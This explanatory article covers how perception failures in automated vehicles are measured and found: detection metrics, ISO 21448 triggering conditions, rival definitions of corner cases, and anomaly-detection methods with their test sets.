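# Corner-case analysis and explainable AI for finding perception failures in automated driving, and their limits

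## What perception systems do and how they fail

Corner-case analysis and explainable AI are two families of methods for finding and understanding perception failures in automated vehicles. Corner-case analysis searches for rare or difficult situations that a vehicle may misread, though researchers disagree on the exact definition of a corner case. Explainable AI covers techniques meant to show why a neural network gave a particular output. A neural network is a program that learns its task from examples instead of following rules that a programmer wrote. Nobody can foresee all of its mistakes, so developers have to look for them.

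Many of these networks sit in the perception module, the part of the driving system that turns data from cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser light) into a description of the scene. *A Sensor-Centric Survey of Autonomous Driving* (Iqbal, Massoud and Noureldin, 2026) lists detected objects, their tracks over time, lane markings, traffic signs and the boundaries of free space among the module's outputs. Other modules predict how other road users will move, plan a path, and steer and brake. In this design the planner works only from the description, not from the image, so it cannot plan to slow down for a pedestrian who is missing from the description.

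How good the description of the scene must be depends on the driving task. *Towards a Framework to Manage Perceptual Uncertainty for Safe Automated Driving* (Czarnecki and Salay, 2018) uses road damage as an example. Overlooking slight roughness makes the ride less comfortable, while overlooking a big pothole is a safety matter. A single output that differs from the true scene is a misperception. Misbehaviour is a wider term for any failure of the perception module to provide what safe driving requires, whether through one misperception at a bad moment or through a recurring weakness.

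### From pixels to an object list

An object detector is a neural network that finds road users and obstacles. Its input is a camera image, represented as a grid with one or more numbers for each pixel. Iqbal and colleagues describe an automotive image sensor with 5.4 million pixels. The network passes these numbers through many layers, each of which multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the results and applies a simple non-linear function. During training, an algorithm adjusts the weights until the outputs are close to the labels that people attached to example images.

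The detector outputs a set of candidates, each with a rectangle in the image (a bounding box), a class such as "pedestrian" or "car", and a confidence score between 0 and 1. There are usually far more candidates than objects, with several on the same person, so a step called non-maximum suppression keeps the most confident box in each overlapping group and drops the others. The developers also set a confidence threshold, and only boxes that score above it go into the object list.

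In *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception*, Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues (2024) warn against reading a confidence of 0.8 as an 80 per cent chance that the detector is right. Networks typically give poorly calibrated scores, and the usual way of computing them assumes that everything in the world belongs to one of the classes in the training data, but streets also contain objects outside those classes.

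### Counting the errors

To score a detector, testers compare its boxes with boxes that human labellers have drawn around the real objects. They usually measure how well two boxes match by intersection over union (IoU), the area the boxes share divided by the total area they cover. *Beyond Overall Accuracy* (Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues, 2025) follows a common rule and accepts a match when the IoU is at least 0.5. If a pedestrian's labelled box is 40 pixels wide and 100 tall, and the predicted box is the same size but 10 pixels too far to the right, the boxes share 3,000 pixels and together cover 5,000. The IoU is then 0.6, so the detection counts as correct. If the predicted box is 15 pixels too far to the right, the IoU drops to about 0.45 and the detection no longer counts.

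Other testers measure the distance between the centres of the two boxes. Ceccarelli and Montecchi (2022), in *Evaluating Object (mis)Detection from a Safety and Reliability Perspective*, do this for three-dimensional boxes and accept a detection if the distance is below a set limit.

A real object without a matching box is a miss, or false negative. A reported box without a matching object is a ghost detection, or false positive. The pedestrian whose box sat 15 pixels off produces one of each, because her labelled box and the detector's box both go unmatched. Nobody counts the places where the detector correctly reported nothing, because the number of possible boxes that contain no object is unlimited.

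Two ratios summarise the counts. Precision is the number of correct detections divided by all reported detections. Recall is the number of correct detections divided by all real objects, and the miss rate is one minus recall. Suppose a street scene holds ten pedestrians and a detector produces the following results at three settings of the threshold (the numbers are invented):

| Threshold | Boxes reported | Correct | Ghosts | Misses | Precision | Recall |
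|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 14 | 9 | 5 | 1 | 9/14 = 0.64 | 9/10 = 0.90 |
| 0.50 | 9 | 7 | 2 | 3 | 7/9 = 0.78 | 7/10 = 0.70 |
| 0.75 | 6 | 5 | 1 | 5 | 5/6 = 0.83 | 5/10 = 0.50 |

Every row of the table uses the same network and image, and only the confidence cut-off changes. Raising the cut-off removes low-scoring candidates, including some real pedestrians that the network detected only weakly. Lowering it restores them, along with shadows and signposts that have similar scores. No cut-off eliminates both kinds of error as long as the scores of real and false pedestrians overlap, and they do. *Fairness in Autonomous Driving* (2024) reports pedestrian ghosts with confidences as high as 0.8, which is enough to pass even the strictest cut-off in the table.

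In real tests, the miss rate depends heavily on the threshold. Khoshkdahan and colleagues ran eight detectors on 194,909 labelled pedestrians in street scenes from 31 European cities. The small version of YOLOv12, a general-purpose detector, missed 5.92 per cent of them with the threshold at zero and 61.96 per cent with it at 0.75. For Cascade R-CNN, a model trained specifically on pedestrians, the miss rate rose from 1.20 to 10.80 per cent over the same range. A miss rate is hard to interpret without both its threshold and its precision. The low rates here are less impressive than they look, because a threshold of zero accepts every random guess and the comparison doesn't report how many false detections resulted.

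Average precision, the most common single-number measure, covers all thresholds. It is the sum of the precision at each threshold, weighted by the recall gained over the next stricter threshold. With only the three rows above, it is 0.50 × 0.83 + 0.20 × 0.78 + 0.20 × 0.64, or about 0.70.

None of these figures distinguishes a pedestrian on the far pavement from one in the vehicle's lane. Ceccarelli and Montecchi object to this. They weighted each object by its distance, its closest approach and the time until that approach, then re-scored nine detectors on a public driving dataset. In several settings, the detector with the best conventional score was no longer the preferable one. They also associate missed objects with danger to people, and false detections mostly with interruptions to the ride. This understates the risk of false detections a little, since a car that brakes hard for nothing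 can be hit from behind.

### Why the weights do not give the reason

When a conventional program makes a mistake, an engineer can step through the code and find the line responsible. An engineer can also inspect every weight in a detector, but this reveals almost nothing about why the detector made a mistake. No weight stands for "pedestrian" or "glare". A single weight contributes to many outputs, and its effect on any of them depends on the other weights and on the image, because the non-linear functions between the layers pass some signals and suppress others.

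Abrecht and colleagues, who work at the automotive supplier Bosch, give two reasons why perception networks are hard to interpret. First, the networks learn their own features, which engineers used to design by hand, and most of these make no intuitive sense to a person. Second, the networks have so many neurons and non-linear steps that it is hard to see how the features lead to the output. Safety evaluation is therefore mostly limited to statistical tests of a black box. Even good test results leave room for doubt, because two networks can reach the same score on the same data and still have quite different weaknesses.

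### The conditions a vehicle must cope with

An error counts against a system's design only if it occurs in conditions where the system is supposed to work, since no manufacturer claims that a vehicle can drive anywhere at any time. These conditions are called the operational design domain, or ODD. The standard definition comes from SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), known as J3016. As quoted by Abrecht and colleagues, it defines the ODD as the "operating conditions under which a given driving automation system" or one of its features "is specifically designed to function". Its examples include limits of environment, geography and time of day, as well as traffic or road features that must be present or absent. A mountain road is outside the ODD of a system built for motorways, so the design does not cover what the system's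 detector does there.

The ODD is a coarse description in words, such as "city streets, daylight, dry or light rain". The detector works on pixels, and the ODD cannot list every combination of clothing, shadow and reflection that a camera will capture on such streets. The world also changes after the description is finished. Abrecht and colleagues give the example of electric scooters, which many datasets lack and which a detector would generally classify as pedestrians.

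Exposure is the share of driving (or of encounters with road users) that takes place under a given condition. The operational design domain (ODD) does not by itself show how often any condition occurs, so exposure is needed as well. For example, low sun and overcast sky may both count as "daylight" but differ greatly in exposure.

### From low sun to a car that does not brake

A detector can miss a pedestrian even when the camera is intact and the software runs as written. An older safety standard, ISO 26262, deals with faults such as broken hardware and programming errors. *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), usually called ISO 21448 or SOTIF, covers failures that occur without such faults. It identifies the inability to perceive the environment correctly as a possible cause of danger and describes this as particularly relevant to machine learning. As of July 2026,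 its second edition was still a working draft.

ISO 21448 describes such failures as a chain. A triggering condition in the scene activates a functional insufficiency of the system, which produces a wrong output that contributes to hazardous vehicle behaviour.

Suppose an automated car is driving west along a city street late on a clear afternoon when a woman steps off the kerb with the low sun just behind her. The camera has to capture bright sky and deep shadow in one frame. Iqbal and colleagues put the dynamic range needed for such scenes at about 120 decibels or more, which for an image sensor means a ratio of a million to one between the brightest and darkest light it can record. In the image, the woman is a dark shape with washed-out edges. The triggering condition is the low sun together with the person in front of it. Czarnecki and Kuwajima (2023), in *STEAM & MoSAFE*, count the missed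 object as part of the trigger, along with whatever else in the scene helped to hide it.

The training data contained few backlit people, so the network recognises them poorly, which is the functional insufficiency. It gives a backlit pedestrian's bounding box a confidence of 0.3, below the threshold of 0.5, and the wrong output is an object list that omits her. The planner therefore treats the lane as clear, and the car's failure to brake is the hazardous behaviour. Whether anyone is harmed still depends on the situation, since the pedestrian may notice the car and step back.

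The standard distinguishes two kinds of functional insufficiency. A performance insufficiency is a limit of what the technology can do, as in the woman's case. An insufficiency of specification is a flaw in the requirements. For example, if the developers required too short a detection range for the speeds in the ODD, a detector could meet its specification and still detect her too late.

How long an error lasts also matters. At 50 km/h a car covers about 14 metres a second, or 70 centimetres between images if the camera takes 20 a second. Braking harder afterwards can make up for an error in one image. Czarnecki and Kuwajima argue that a momentary error is usually harmless and that danger comes from patterns of errors over time, such as an obstacle that stays undetected through most of the approach. They add that the standard's basic model lacks the concepts to express this. Most detector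 tests count misses per image, so their results cannot be read directly as a count of dangerous moments.

*On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems* (2023) points out that the standard's definitions are circular, which is a problem for anyone searching for failures. The standard presents hazardous behaviour as the result of insufficiencies and triggering conditions, and defines both of these by their contribution to hazardous behaviour. Taken literally, this means low sun is not a triggering condition when the missed pedestrian is standing safely on the pavement, even though the detector has the same weakness as when the pedestrian is in danger. It is more practical to call any condition a trigger if it turns a weakness into a wrong output, whatever the vehicle then does. Abrecht and colleagues in effect do this. In one of their examples, a network mistakes an unfamiliar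 stop sign for another sign that also requires stopping, so the error leads to no hazard.

### Known and unknown scenarios

ISO 21448 sorts driving scenarios by whether they lead to hazardous behaviour and by whether the developers know about them. Patel, Jung and Khatun (2025), in *A Systematic Literature Review on Safety of the Intended Functionality*, give the numbering:

| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
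|---|---|---|
| Known | Area 1 | Area 2 |
| Unknown | Area 4 | Area 3 |

The scenario with the woman on the kerb belongs in area 3 until someone notices the problem with low sun. Once a test drive has recorded such a miss, the scenario moves to area 2. The developers might then add training images, fit a second type of sensor or exclude low sun from the ODD. If the remedy works, the scenario moves to area 1.

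However, a smaller area 3 does not necessarily make a car safer. In *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data*, Reichenbächer, Hipp and Bringmann (2024) stress that the size of an area represents the number of scenarios in it, not their risk. Risk also depends on how likely each scenario is and how severe the harm would be. By their account, the standard requires developers to evaluate known scenarios explicitly and, for unknown scenarios, to show through statistical testing that the remaining risk is low enough.

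Those statistics are hard to get right because triggers and dangerous situations often occur together. Suppose low sun accounts for 2 per cent of driving and people cross in front of the car during 5 per cent of it. If the two were independent, they would coincide in 0.1 per cent of driving. But the sun is low at hours when many people are walking home. If people cross during 15 per cent of low-sun driving, the true figure is 0.3 per cent, three times as high. Reichenbächer and colleagues note that the standard requires developers to account for this dependence.

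### Two questions about an error

A search for failures can be designed to find out why a particular error happened, or how often errors occur and under which conditions.

The first question calls for a local explanation, which accounts for one output. For the woman on the kerb, this might be an image marking the pixels that lowered her score, such as those in the glare around her head. A global explanation describes how the model behaves across many inputs, for instance that the detector relies heavily on people's legs.

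A global explanation does not by itself answer the second question, because it need not include any rate. Khoshkdahan and colleagues report such rates. Averaged over their eight detectors at a threshold of 0.25, the miss rate was 21.1 percentage points higher when a hip, knee or ankle was hidden than when it was visible. For an eye, ear or the nose, the difference was 4.7 points. These figures come from counting misses and do not explain what happens inside the networks. Estimating how many pedestrians a car will miss in a year of driving would also require exposure figures.

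An engineer can start from the recorded frame and the network to find out why the detector missed the woman. Measuring how often it misses people in low sun requires a large sample of such encounters, including all the pedestrians it detected.

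## What counts as a corner case

To collect situations like the one with the woman in the low sun, a developer needs a rule for which recordings to keep. Researchers have proposed several rules under the name "corner case", and they pick out different recordings. The differences are visible when each rule is applied to the same three scenes: a bear in the middle of a residential street, an evening traffic jam, and a pedestrian crossing the road in fog.

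### Parameters at their limits

The term comes from engineering, where testers describe a situation by parameters such as visibility, speed and road gradient. With two parameters, the situations designers expect fill a rectangle. Along an edge, one parameter is at its limit, and at a corner both are. Each additional parameter doubles the number of corners, so 20 parameters give more than a million. *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* (2026) cites the size of this space as the reason people cannot write a comprehensive set of test scenarios by hand.

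The definitions in use follow this picture only loosely. In Kalisvaart's *Introducing Edge Cases* (2021), a single parameter triggers the fault in an edge case, and a combination of parameters triggers it in a corner case. *Corner case* (2020), an entry in the British Standards Institution (BSI) vocabulary, defines a corner case as a rare but plausible combination of two or more independent parameter values, without mentioning faults. A note in BSI's *Edge case* (2022) instead describes a corner case as a combination of rare values. The two descriptions differ because ordinary values can combine in rare ways. A jogger in shorts on a snowy street is rare, although snow is ordinary in January and bare legs are ordinary in July.

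Koopman, Kane and Black (2019), in *Dealing with Edge Cases in Autonomous Vehicle Validation*, describe a corner case as a combination of normal operating parameters. They describe an edge case as a rare situation that needs specific design attention before the vehicle can handle it safely, so a corner case that the system handles without such attention is not an edge case. Rahmani, Rieder and colleagues (2024), in *A Systematic Review of Edge Case Detection in Automated Driving*, quote them as saying that a situation stops being an edge case once engineers have identified and dealt with it. The review covers both terms because many researchers use them interchangeably.

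The pedestrian in fog is an edge case if the fog alone brings visibility close to its limit. If the fog is moderate and the detector performs poorly only because she also wears a grey coat, the scene is a corner case under Kalisvaart's rule.

The bear is an edge case. *Topics to be addressed for edge cases* (2021), a collection of notes on the European platform Connected Automated Driving, includes an unexpected animal on a highway among its examples. But this classification assumes a parameter for the type of object on the road, with "bear" as one of its values, and a list of parameters covers only what somebody thought to include. The traffic jam is on an edge of the rectangle because the density of vehicles is at its upper limit, but jams are too common to meet either BSI's or Koopman et al.'s definition of an edge case.

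### An unpredictable object near the car's path

*Towards Corner Case Detection for Autonomous Driving* (Bolte, Bär et al., 2019) ties the term to perception, defining a corner case as a relevant object in a relevant location that a modern driving system cannot predict. An aircraft that suddenly enters the camera image may be unpredictable, but it usually doesn't count because it is irrelevant to driving. A pedestrian behaving erratically doesn't count either if they are far enough from the vehicle and its future path. The definition requires unpredictability because Bolte and colleagues expect a system to act suitably in any situation it can predict, however odd. That seems optimistic, since a car can predict a pedestrian's movement correctly and still be going too fast to stop.

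In the proposed system, one network predicts the next camera image from the previous ones, and a large difference between the predicted and real images signals something unpredictable. A second network assigns every pixel to one of 19 classes. Eight of these count as relevant: person, rider, car, truck, bus, train, motorcycle and bicycle.

A bear that lunges towards the car's path fits the written definition, because Bolte and colleagues describe moving objects on the ground as highly relevant. But the class list has no animals, so the bear fits it only if the network misclassifies it as a person. The cars in the jam are relevant and close, but they move slowly and the next image is easy to predict, so there is no corner case until a driver suddenly pulls out. The pedestrian in fog is a corner case if she appears abruptly in front of the car, but not if she has been walking steadily in view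 for several seconds. Even when she appears abruptly, the system raises no alarm if the second network fails to detect her in the fog, because it then finds no relevant object.

### Levels and layers

Breitenstein, Termöhlen and colleagues (2021), in *Corner Cases for Visual Perception in Automated Driving*, adopt Bolte's definition and sort corner cases into five levels, ordered by how hard they should in theory be to detect. Heidecker, Breitenstein and colleagues (2021), in *An Application-Driven Conceptualization of Corner Cases for Perception in Highly Automated Driving*, regrouped the levels into layers so that they would also suit lidar and radar. The examples in the table come from Breitenstein and colleagues:

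| Level | What is out of the ordinary | Example | Heidecker's layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel | The values of some or many pixels | The setting sun blinds the camera | Sensor |
| Domain | The appearance or surroundings of the whole scene | Snow is piled along a city street | Content |
| Object | The kind of object | A bear stands in a residential street | Content |
| Scene | The place or number of familiar objects | Rush hour brings a major traffic jam | Content |
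| Scenario | The course of events over several images | A person steps out from behind a parked trailer | Temporal |

The woman in the low sun is a pixel-level case here. The pedestrian in fog is a domain-level case because the fog changes how the whole scene looks, though a pedestrian is still a familiar kind of object.

The sensor layer has two parts, one for damaged or failing hardware and one for external physical influences. *One Ontology to Rule Them All* (2022) lists examples for different sensors. A camera may have a dead pixel (hardware) or dirt on its lens (physical), and a radar may have low voltage (hardware) or interference (physical).

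The scheme makes it easy to classify a recording, and Breitenstein and colleagues describe their examples in enough detail to stage them. But the levels only sort corner cases and provide no test of whether something is one. Several of the examples don't meet Bolte's definition, which the same researchers adopt. A leaf on the windscreen, which they place at the pixel level, is not a relevant object in Bolte's sense. They list a traffic jam as an unusual quantity of familiar objects, but they describe it as happening in the evening, when most people are on their way home from work, which makes it easy to predict.

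### Cases that depend on the model

Heidecker and colleagues added a method layer for corner cases that arise from the machine-learning method itself. *Description of Corner Cases in Automated Driving* (Bogdoll, Breitenstein and colleagues, 2021) explains that such a case occurs when a model reaches its limits, for instance because its training data was incomplete.

Whether the three scenes belong in this layer depends on the network, so each network has its own set of method-layer cases. The bear belongs there for a network that misses it, but not for one that detects an obstacle, and the same goes for the cars and the pedestrian. The layer also overlaps with the others, since a bear that the network misses is both an object-level case and a method-layer case.

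Ouyang, Marco and colleagues (2021), in *Corner case data description and detection*, define corner cases by how easily the output of a classifier changes. An image is a corner case if a small change to it is enough to produce a wrong label. If f is the network, x the image, y its correct label and ε the largest change allowed, one can write this as

f(x + δ) ≠ y for some change δ no larger than ε.

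This covers images that the network already gets wrong, since δ may be zero. It also covers correctly labelled images close to the decision boundary, which separates inputs that receive different labels.

Under this definition, the pedestrian in fog is a corner case even if the detector still finds her. Suppose it gives her a confidence of 0.52 and the threshold is 0.5. Slightly thicker fog would lower her score to 0.48 and remove her from the object list. The cars in the jam are large and close, so a small change is less likely to affect their detection. A network without a class for bears cannot label one correctly, so every picture of a bear is a corner case. If the network firmly labels the bear a dog, far from any decision boundary, the error becomes apparent only when a person supplies the right label.

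Whether an image counts as a corner case also depends on which changes δ are allowed. Researchers can construct faint noise patterns that make a network mislabel ordinary photographs. If δ can be such a pattern, many everyday images count as corner cases.

### Low probability under the training data

Schmidt, Körner and Günnemann (2025), in *A Machine Learning Perspective on Automated Driving Corner Cases*, start from the data. They object that lists of examples reflect what people find difficult and ignore what the training set covers. In their definition, x is what the sensor records, y is its label, and P is the probability distribution of the recordings and labels seen in training. A new recording is a corner case if and only if

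P(x, y) ≈ 0.

In words, judging by the training data, this pair of recording and label should almost never occur. Schmidt and colleagues distinguish two kinds. In a semantic corner case, an unfamiliar object appears in an otherwise familiar image:

P(y) ≈ 0, P(part of x) ≈ 0 and P(x) > 0.

The label has almost no precedent in the training data, and neither does the part of the image that contains the object, but the image as a whole does. In a covariate corner case, the image as a whole is unfamiliar while its content is not:

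P(x) ≈ 0 and P(y) > 0.

If a network's training images show neither bears nor fog, a bear is a semantic corner case and a pedestrian in fog is a covariate one. A traffic jam is not a corner case if the training data include traffic jams.

These formulas are not fully precise. Schmidt and colleagues do not say how small a probability must be to count as almost zero. A finite training set, taken literally as the distribution, gives probability zero to every image outside it. Anyone who applies the definition must therefore first estimate a smoother distribution, and whether an image counts as a corner case depends on that estimate. The two special kinds, covariate and semantic, also do not cover every corner case. A bear in fog is not a covariate case, because its label is unfamiliar, and it is not a semantic case, because the image as a whole is unfamiliar. It meets only the general definition,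 even though Schmidt and colleagues tested their detection method on combinations of fog and unknown objects.

The definition does not require a corner case to be dangerous or relevant. Schmidt and colleagues note that Cityscapes, a widely used set of street images, contains no aeroplanes. An aeroplane in the sky is therefore a corner case for a network trained on Cityscapes. Bolte and colleagues, by contrast, used an aircraft as an example of something that is not a corner case.

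Koopman has since moved towards a similar view. In *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, he calls anything under-represented in the training data an edge case, even if it is common on the road. One of his examples is a construction worker's high-visibility vest, if the training data came from drives that avoided construction zones. His team found that an early perception system had trouble detecting people in bright yellow clothing, apparently because its training data included neither rain nor construction zones.

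He also claims that whenever an automated vehicle without an equipment defect makes a mistake, it has by definition met an edge case. This treats every misperception as a gap in the training data, which is hard to accept for errors that no training could prevent, such as missing a pedestrian completely hidden from the camera by thick fog.

### When a corner case stops being one

Schmidt and colleagues note that, under their definition, a corner case stops being one when developers add enough similar data. Once the training set contains enough foggy street scenes, P(x) is no longer close to zero and the pedestrian in fog is an ordinary sample.

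Under the five levels, adding training data generally doesn't change whether something counts as a corner case. Some of Breitenstein and colleagues' examples refer to training, such as a trip to the countryside with a system that has learned only from city images. But the bear is on the list because nobody expects one in a residential area, and it would be just as surprising there if the system had trained on ten thousand images of bears.

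The traffic jam shows the drawback of a list made without regard to the system. At SAE's Level 3, a car drives itself under set conditions and the driver must take over on request. Schmidt and colleagues point out that the existing Level 3 systems from BMW and Daimler operated only in traffic jams. Traffic jams, which Breitenstein and colleagues classify as an anomaly, were thus the whole operational design domain of products on the market.

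The data-based definition also has a drawback, because a situation can stop being a corner case while the error persists. Koopman warns that retraining does not always work, citing a March 2026 press report about a school district that tried and failed to help train Waymo's robotaxis to stop for school buses. Adding recordings of school buses can make them common enough in a training set that they no longer count as corner cases, but the cars may still fail to stop for them.

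### Unusual, dangerous and misperceived

No two of these definitions treat the three scenes in quite the same way:

| Definition | Bear | Traffic jam | Pedestrian in fog |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameter values | Edge case | Too common | Edge case, or corner case if a second parameter contributes |
| Bolte and colleagues | In words, if unpredictable; not in the class list | Only if a car moves unexpectedly | Only if she appears unexpectedly near the car's path |
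| Five levels | Object level | Scene level | Domain level |
| Method layer | If the network fails | If the network fails | If the network fails |
| Small changes to the image | Yes, if the network has no such class | Unlikely | Yes, if her score is near the threshold |
| Schmidt and colleagues | Semantic, until bears are in the data | No, if jams are in the data | Covariate, until fog is in the data |

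Definitions of a corner case disagree because they rest on different properties of a situation. A situation can be rare, it can be dangerous, and the perception module can misperceive it. Researchers often conflate these properties. Heidecker and colleagues describe corner cases as "unusual, new, and potentially dangerous situations". Bogdoll and colleagues include data that are infrequent or represent a critical situation, and *Corner Cases in Data-Driven Automated Driving* (2023) equates corner cases with critical driving events.

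Each property can occur without the others. Breitenstein and colleagues give the example of a railway crossing with open gates that is new to the perception network. The crossing is safe to cross, and the network may well interpret it correctly.

Overtaking a cyclist is an everyday manoeuvre that can end in a collision even if the car perceives everything correctly. In *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios*, a critical scenario, meaning one with a safety risk, can likewise be either typical or an edge case. Schmidt and colleagues add that some dangerous scenes are not perception problems. No detector can find a child completely hidden from the camera by a parked car, so the remedy is to drive slowly past parked cars.

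A misperception can also be both ordinary and harmless, as when the detector mistakes a person on a roadside billboard, well away from the lane, for a real pedestrian. Other ordinary misperceptions are not always harmless. Khoshkdahan and colleagues measured much higher miss rates for pedestrians with a hidden hip, knee or ankle, and parked cars routinely hide people's legs on most city streets.

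"Unusual" can mean rarely encountered on the road or rare in the training data. The second kind of rarity depends on what the developers recorded. Fog is common on November mornings in many river valleys, but Schmidt and colleagues note that Cityscapes contains no bad weather. Koopman describes training data that form two clusters, one from dry roads and one from wet roads. A damp road falls between them, and the system may not handle it well, although few drivers would call it extreme.

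The word "unknown" causes similar confusion. At the scenario level, Breitenstein and colleagues combine two of the properties. They call a scenario "risky" if it is known and potentially dangerous, "novel" if it is unknown and harmless, and "anomalous" if it is unknown and potentially dangerous. These categories resemble the four areas of ISO 21448, but "unknown" in the standard means that the developers are unaware of a scenario, whereas Breitenstein and colleagues use it for a situation that has not been observed before. Developers may know about railway crossings, for example, but have none in their training set.

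The property used to select corner cases determines what a collection contains. A search for rare images will return many that the detector handled correctly and leave out ordinary ones in which it failed to detect a person. A search for dangerous moments will include near-collisions that another driver caused. Breitenstein, Heidecker and colleagues (2023), in *What Does Really Count?*, try to narrow such collections by estimating which corner cases are relevant to the safety of vulnerable road users, such as pedestrians. Even a relevant corner case may not contain a misperception, and checking for one requires comparing the network's output with the true scene.

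## How corner cases are detected

A corner-case detector takes an image or a short video and computes an anomaly score, which should be high when the input is unlike the training data. Some detectors score the whole image, and others score every pixel. The developers set a threshold, and a score above it raises an alarm. Most detectors are based on the assumption that a corner case has a low probability under the training data. Nobody can compute that probability directly for a street scene, so each detector computes something easier that should rise as the probability falls.

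### Reconstruction error

An autoencoder is a network with two halves. The encoder E compresses an image x into a short list of numbers, and the decoder D tries to rebuild the image from that list. Developers train it on ordinary street scenes. The score is the average squared error over the N pixels:

s(x) = (1/N) Σᵢ (xᵢ − D(E(x))ᵢ)²

Without the averaging, the same calculation gives an error map that shows where the rebuilt image differs from the original. If the training images contained no bears, the network should rebuild the road well and a bear on it badly. Rahmani and colleagues point out that this assumption is unproven. A plain grey crate on asphalt may be easy to rebuild even for a network that has never seen one, while the leaves of an ordinary tree are hard.

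Image resynthesis, a variant of reconstruction, starts with a segmentation network, which assigns a class to every pixel. A second network generates a new street scene from the classes alone. If the first network labelled a bear "person", the new image shows something like a person in the bear's place, and comparing it with the original reveals the difference. Breitenstein and colleagues prefer such generative methods to plain reconstruction for finding unknown objects. SelfOracle, a monitor that tries to predict driving failures, also uses reconstruction error.

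### Error of a predicted video frame

Bolte and colleagues turn the difference between a predicted video frame and the real one into a score. If eᵢ is the error at pixel i, set to zero outside the relevant classes, the score for the frame is

s = Σᵢ eᵢ² · (1 − hᵢ/(H − 1)),

where H is the number of pixel rows and hᵢ is the pixel's row, counted from the bottom. The bottom row has full weight and the top row has none, as a rough substitute for distance from the car. A last step rescales the scores so that the lowest frame gets 0 and the highest gets 1.

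Bolte and colleagues tried this on a demonstration video from Cityscapes. A woman suddenly crossing the road in a bend produced the highest score, and an oncoming car close to the vehicle also scored high. They had no labelled corner cases, so they could not count misses or false alarms. Prediction errors were also large wherever the image had fine texture, which they reduced by blurring both frames before comparing them. Rescaling the scores over a whole recording always gives some frame a score of 1, even if nothing happened.

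### Confidence scores

At each pixel, a segmentation network with K classes produces K raw numbers z₁, …, z_K, called logits. The softmax function turns them into probabilities:

pₖ = exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

The simplest score is s = 1 − max pₖ, where pₖ is the probability the network assigns to class k. The score is high when no class stands out. It typically fails when the network is overconfident. *The Fishyscapes Benchmark* (Blum, Sarlin et al., 2019) shows a tiger that a segmentation network labels "person" with high confidence.

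Softmax also discards the overall size of the logits, because it depends only on the differences between them. With three classes, pixels with logits (8, 4, 4) and (4, 0, 0) both get a top probability of 0.965, although the network responded much more weakly to the second. The maximum-logit score, s = −max zₖ, keeps this information, giving −8 for the first pixel and −4 for the second. So does the energy score, s = −log Σₖ exp(zₖ), which gives −8.04 and −4.04. Both scores therefore rate the second pixel as more suspicious. Neither helps if an unknown object, such as a tiger, produces a high logit for a known class.

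Bayesian methods ask how much the answer varies between plausible versions of the network. A common approximation, Monte Carlo dropout, runs the network T times on the same image and switches off a random selection of its neurons each time. If pᵗ is the prediction of run t, p̄ is the average prediction and H(p) = −Σₖ pₖ log pₖ is the entropy, the score is

s = H(p̄) − (1/T) Σₜ H(pᵗ).

If one run gives a pixel a 100 per cent probability of being road and another gives it a 100 per cent probability of being car, the score is log 2, or about 0.69. If both runs give each class 50 per cent, the score is zero, because the predictions match even though the pixel is ambiguous. The repeated runs take time, and the extra training can reduce accuracy. In Blum and colleagues' test, the segmentation network's mean IoU (the overlap with the true regions, averaged over the classes) fell from 80.3 to 73.8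 per cent.

Evidential methods need only one run. The network outputs a positive number κₖ for each class, which represents the evidence for it, and the score is

u = K / Σₖ κₖ.

With 19 classes and every κₖ equal to 1, u is 1, which means there is no evidence for any class. If the κₖ add up to 190, u is 0.1. Blum and colleagues found that the special training these networks need was often unstable or did not converge.

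### Distance from the training data

A network's intermediate layers turn an image into features, and similar images should have similar features. Schmidt and colleagues average the features over all positions, so that each image becomes a single vector v. They store the vectors of all training images and measure how far a new one lies from its 50th nearest neighbour:

s = ‖v − v₍₅₀₎‖²

Another method fits a Gaussian mixture, a sum of bell-shaped distributions, to the stored vectors and treats an image as suspicious if the fitted density at its vector v is low. Both methods work with an existing network and need no examples of corner cases.

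Averaging across an image works for fog, which changes the whole image, but a small object on the road hardly changes the average. Scoring each position separately avoids this problem, but Blum and colleagues calculated that it would take more than 10,000 neighbour searches per layer for one image, so they trained a network to estimate the density instead. Its average precision fell from 78.9 to 41.9 per cent between two editions of a test set. They link the fall to a change in how they blended pasted objects into the scenes, so the detector had apparently responded partly to traces of the pasting.

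### Segmenting unknown objects

Open-world segmentation classifies known objects and also outlines unknown ones. Two such networks, U3HS and Prior2Former, compute the evidential uncertainty of every pixel and group uncertain pixels into objects.

To improve on raw uncertainty, many developers paste foreign objects into street scenes and train a network to find them. Mu, Chen and Xu (2026) argue in *LARAD* that this teaches networks to spot unfamiliar textures, so they miss a traffic cone or rubbish bin in the lane that looks just like the ones at the roadside. They built more than 6,000 training images by moving objects from Cityscapes scenes onto the road. Their detector first computes an uncertainty score, 1 − max pₖ, for every pixel. A small added branch then compares areas scoring above 0.1 with their surroundings and outlines the anomalies. Mu and colleagues concede that relying on layout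 makes the detector less sensitive to very small, isolated obstacles.

Other recent detectors use CLIP, a vision-language model trained to match images with text. *Vision-Language Feature Alignment for Road Anomaly Segmentation* (He, Tang and colleagues, 2026) aligns a segmentation network's features with CLIP's representations of the known class names, which suppresses false alarms in the background. *Road-Aware Anomaly Segmentation with Query-Guided Polygons and CLIP in Autonomous Driving* (2026) outlines the road and uses CLIP to check candidate anomalies on it. Mu and colleagues object that vision-language models do not explicitly represent spatial relations, so they have trouble determining whether an object belongs where it is.

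### Test sets

*Lost and Found* (2016) introduced more than 2,000 labelled stereo images of small hazards such as lost cargo. The survey *Perception Datasets for Anomaly Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2023) reports that the images show 42 types of object and were recorded in the Stuttgart area. Some of these objects are children and bicycles, which also appear in Cityscapes, so they are not anomalies for a network trained on Cityscapes.

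Blum and colleagues removed those sequences for Fishyscapes and labelled the background. They also pasted animals, furniture and other foreign objects into Cityscapes scenes. A third part of the benchmark used new objects from the web every three months, to catch methods that had only learned the old ones.

Chan, Lis and colleagues (2021), in *SegmentMeIfYouCan*, used only real images. Their anomaly track has 100 images from around the world, with objects that fit none of the Cityscapes classes. Their obstacle track has 327 images and tests whether methods detect anything on the road that the car cannot drive over. They keep the test labels private so that developers cannot fit their methods to those labels.

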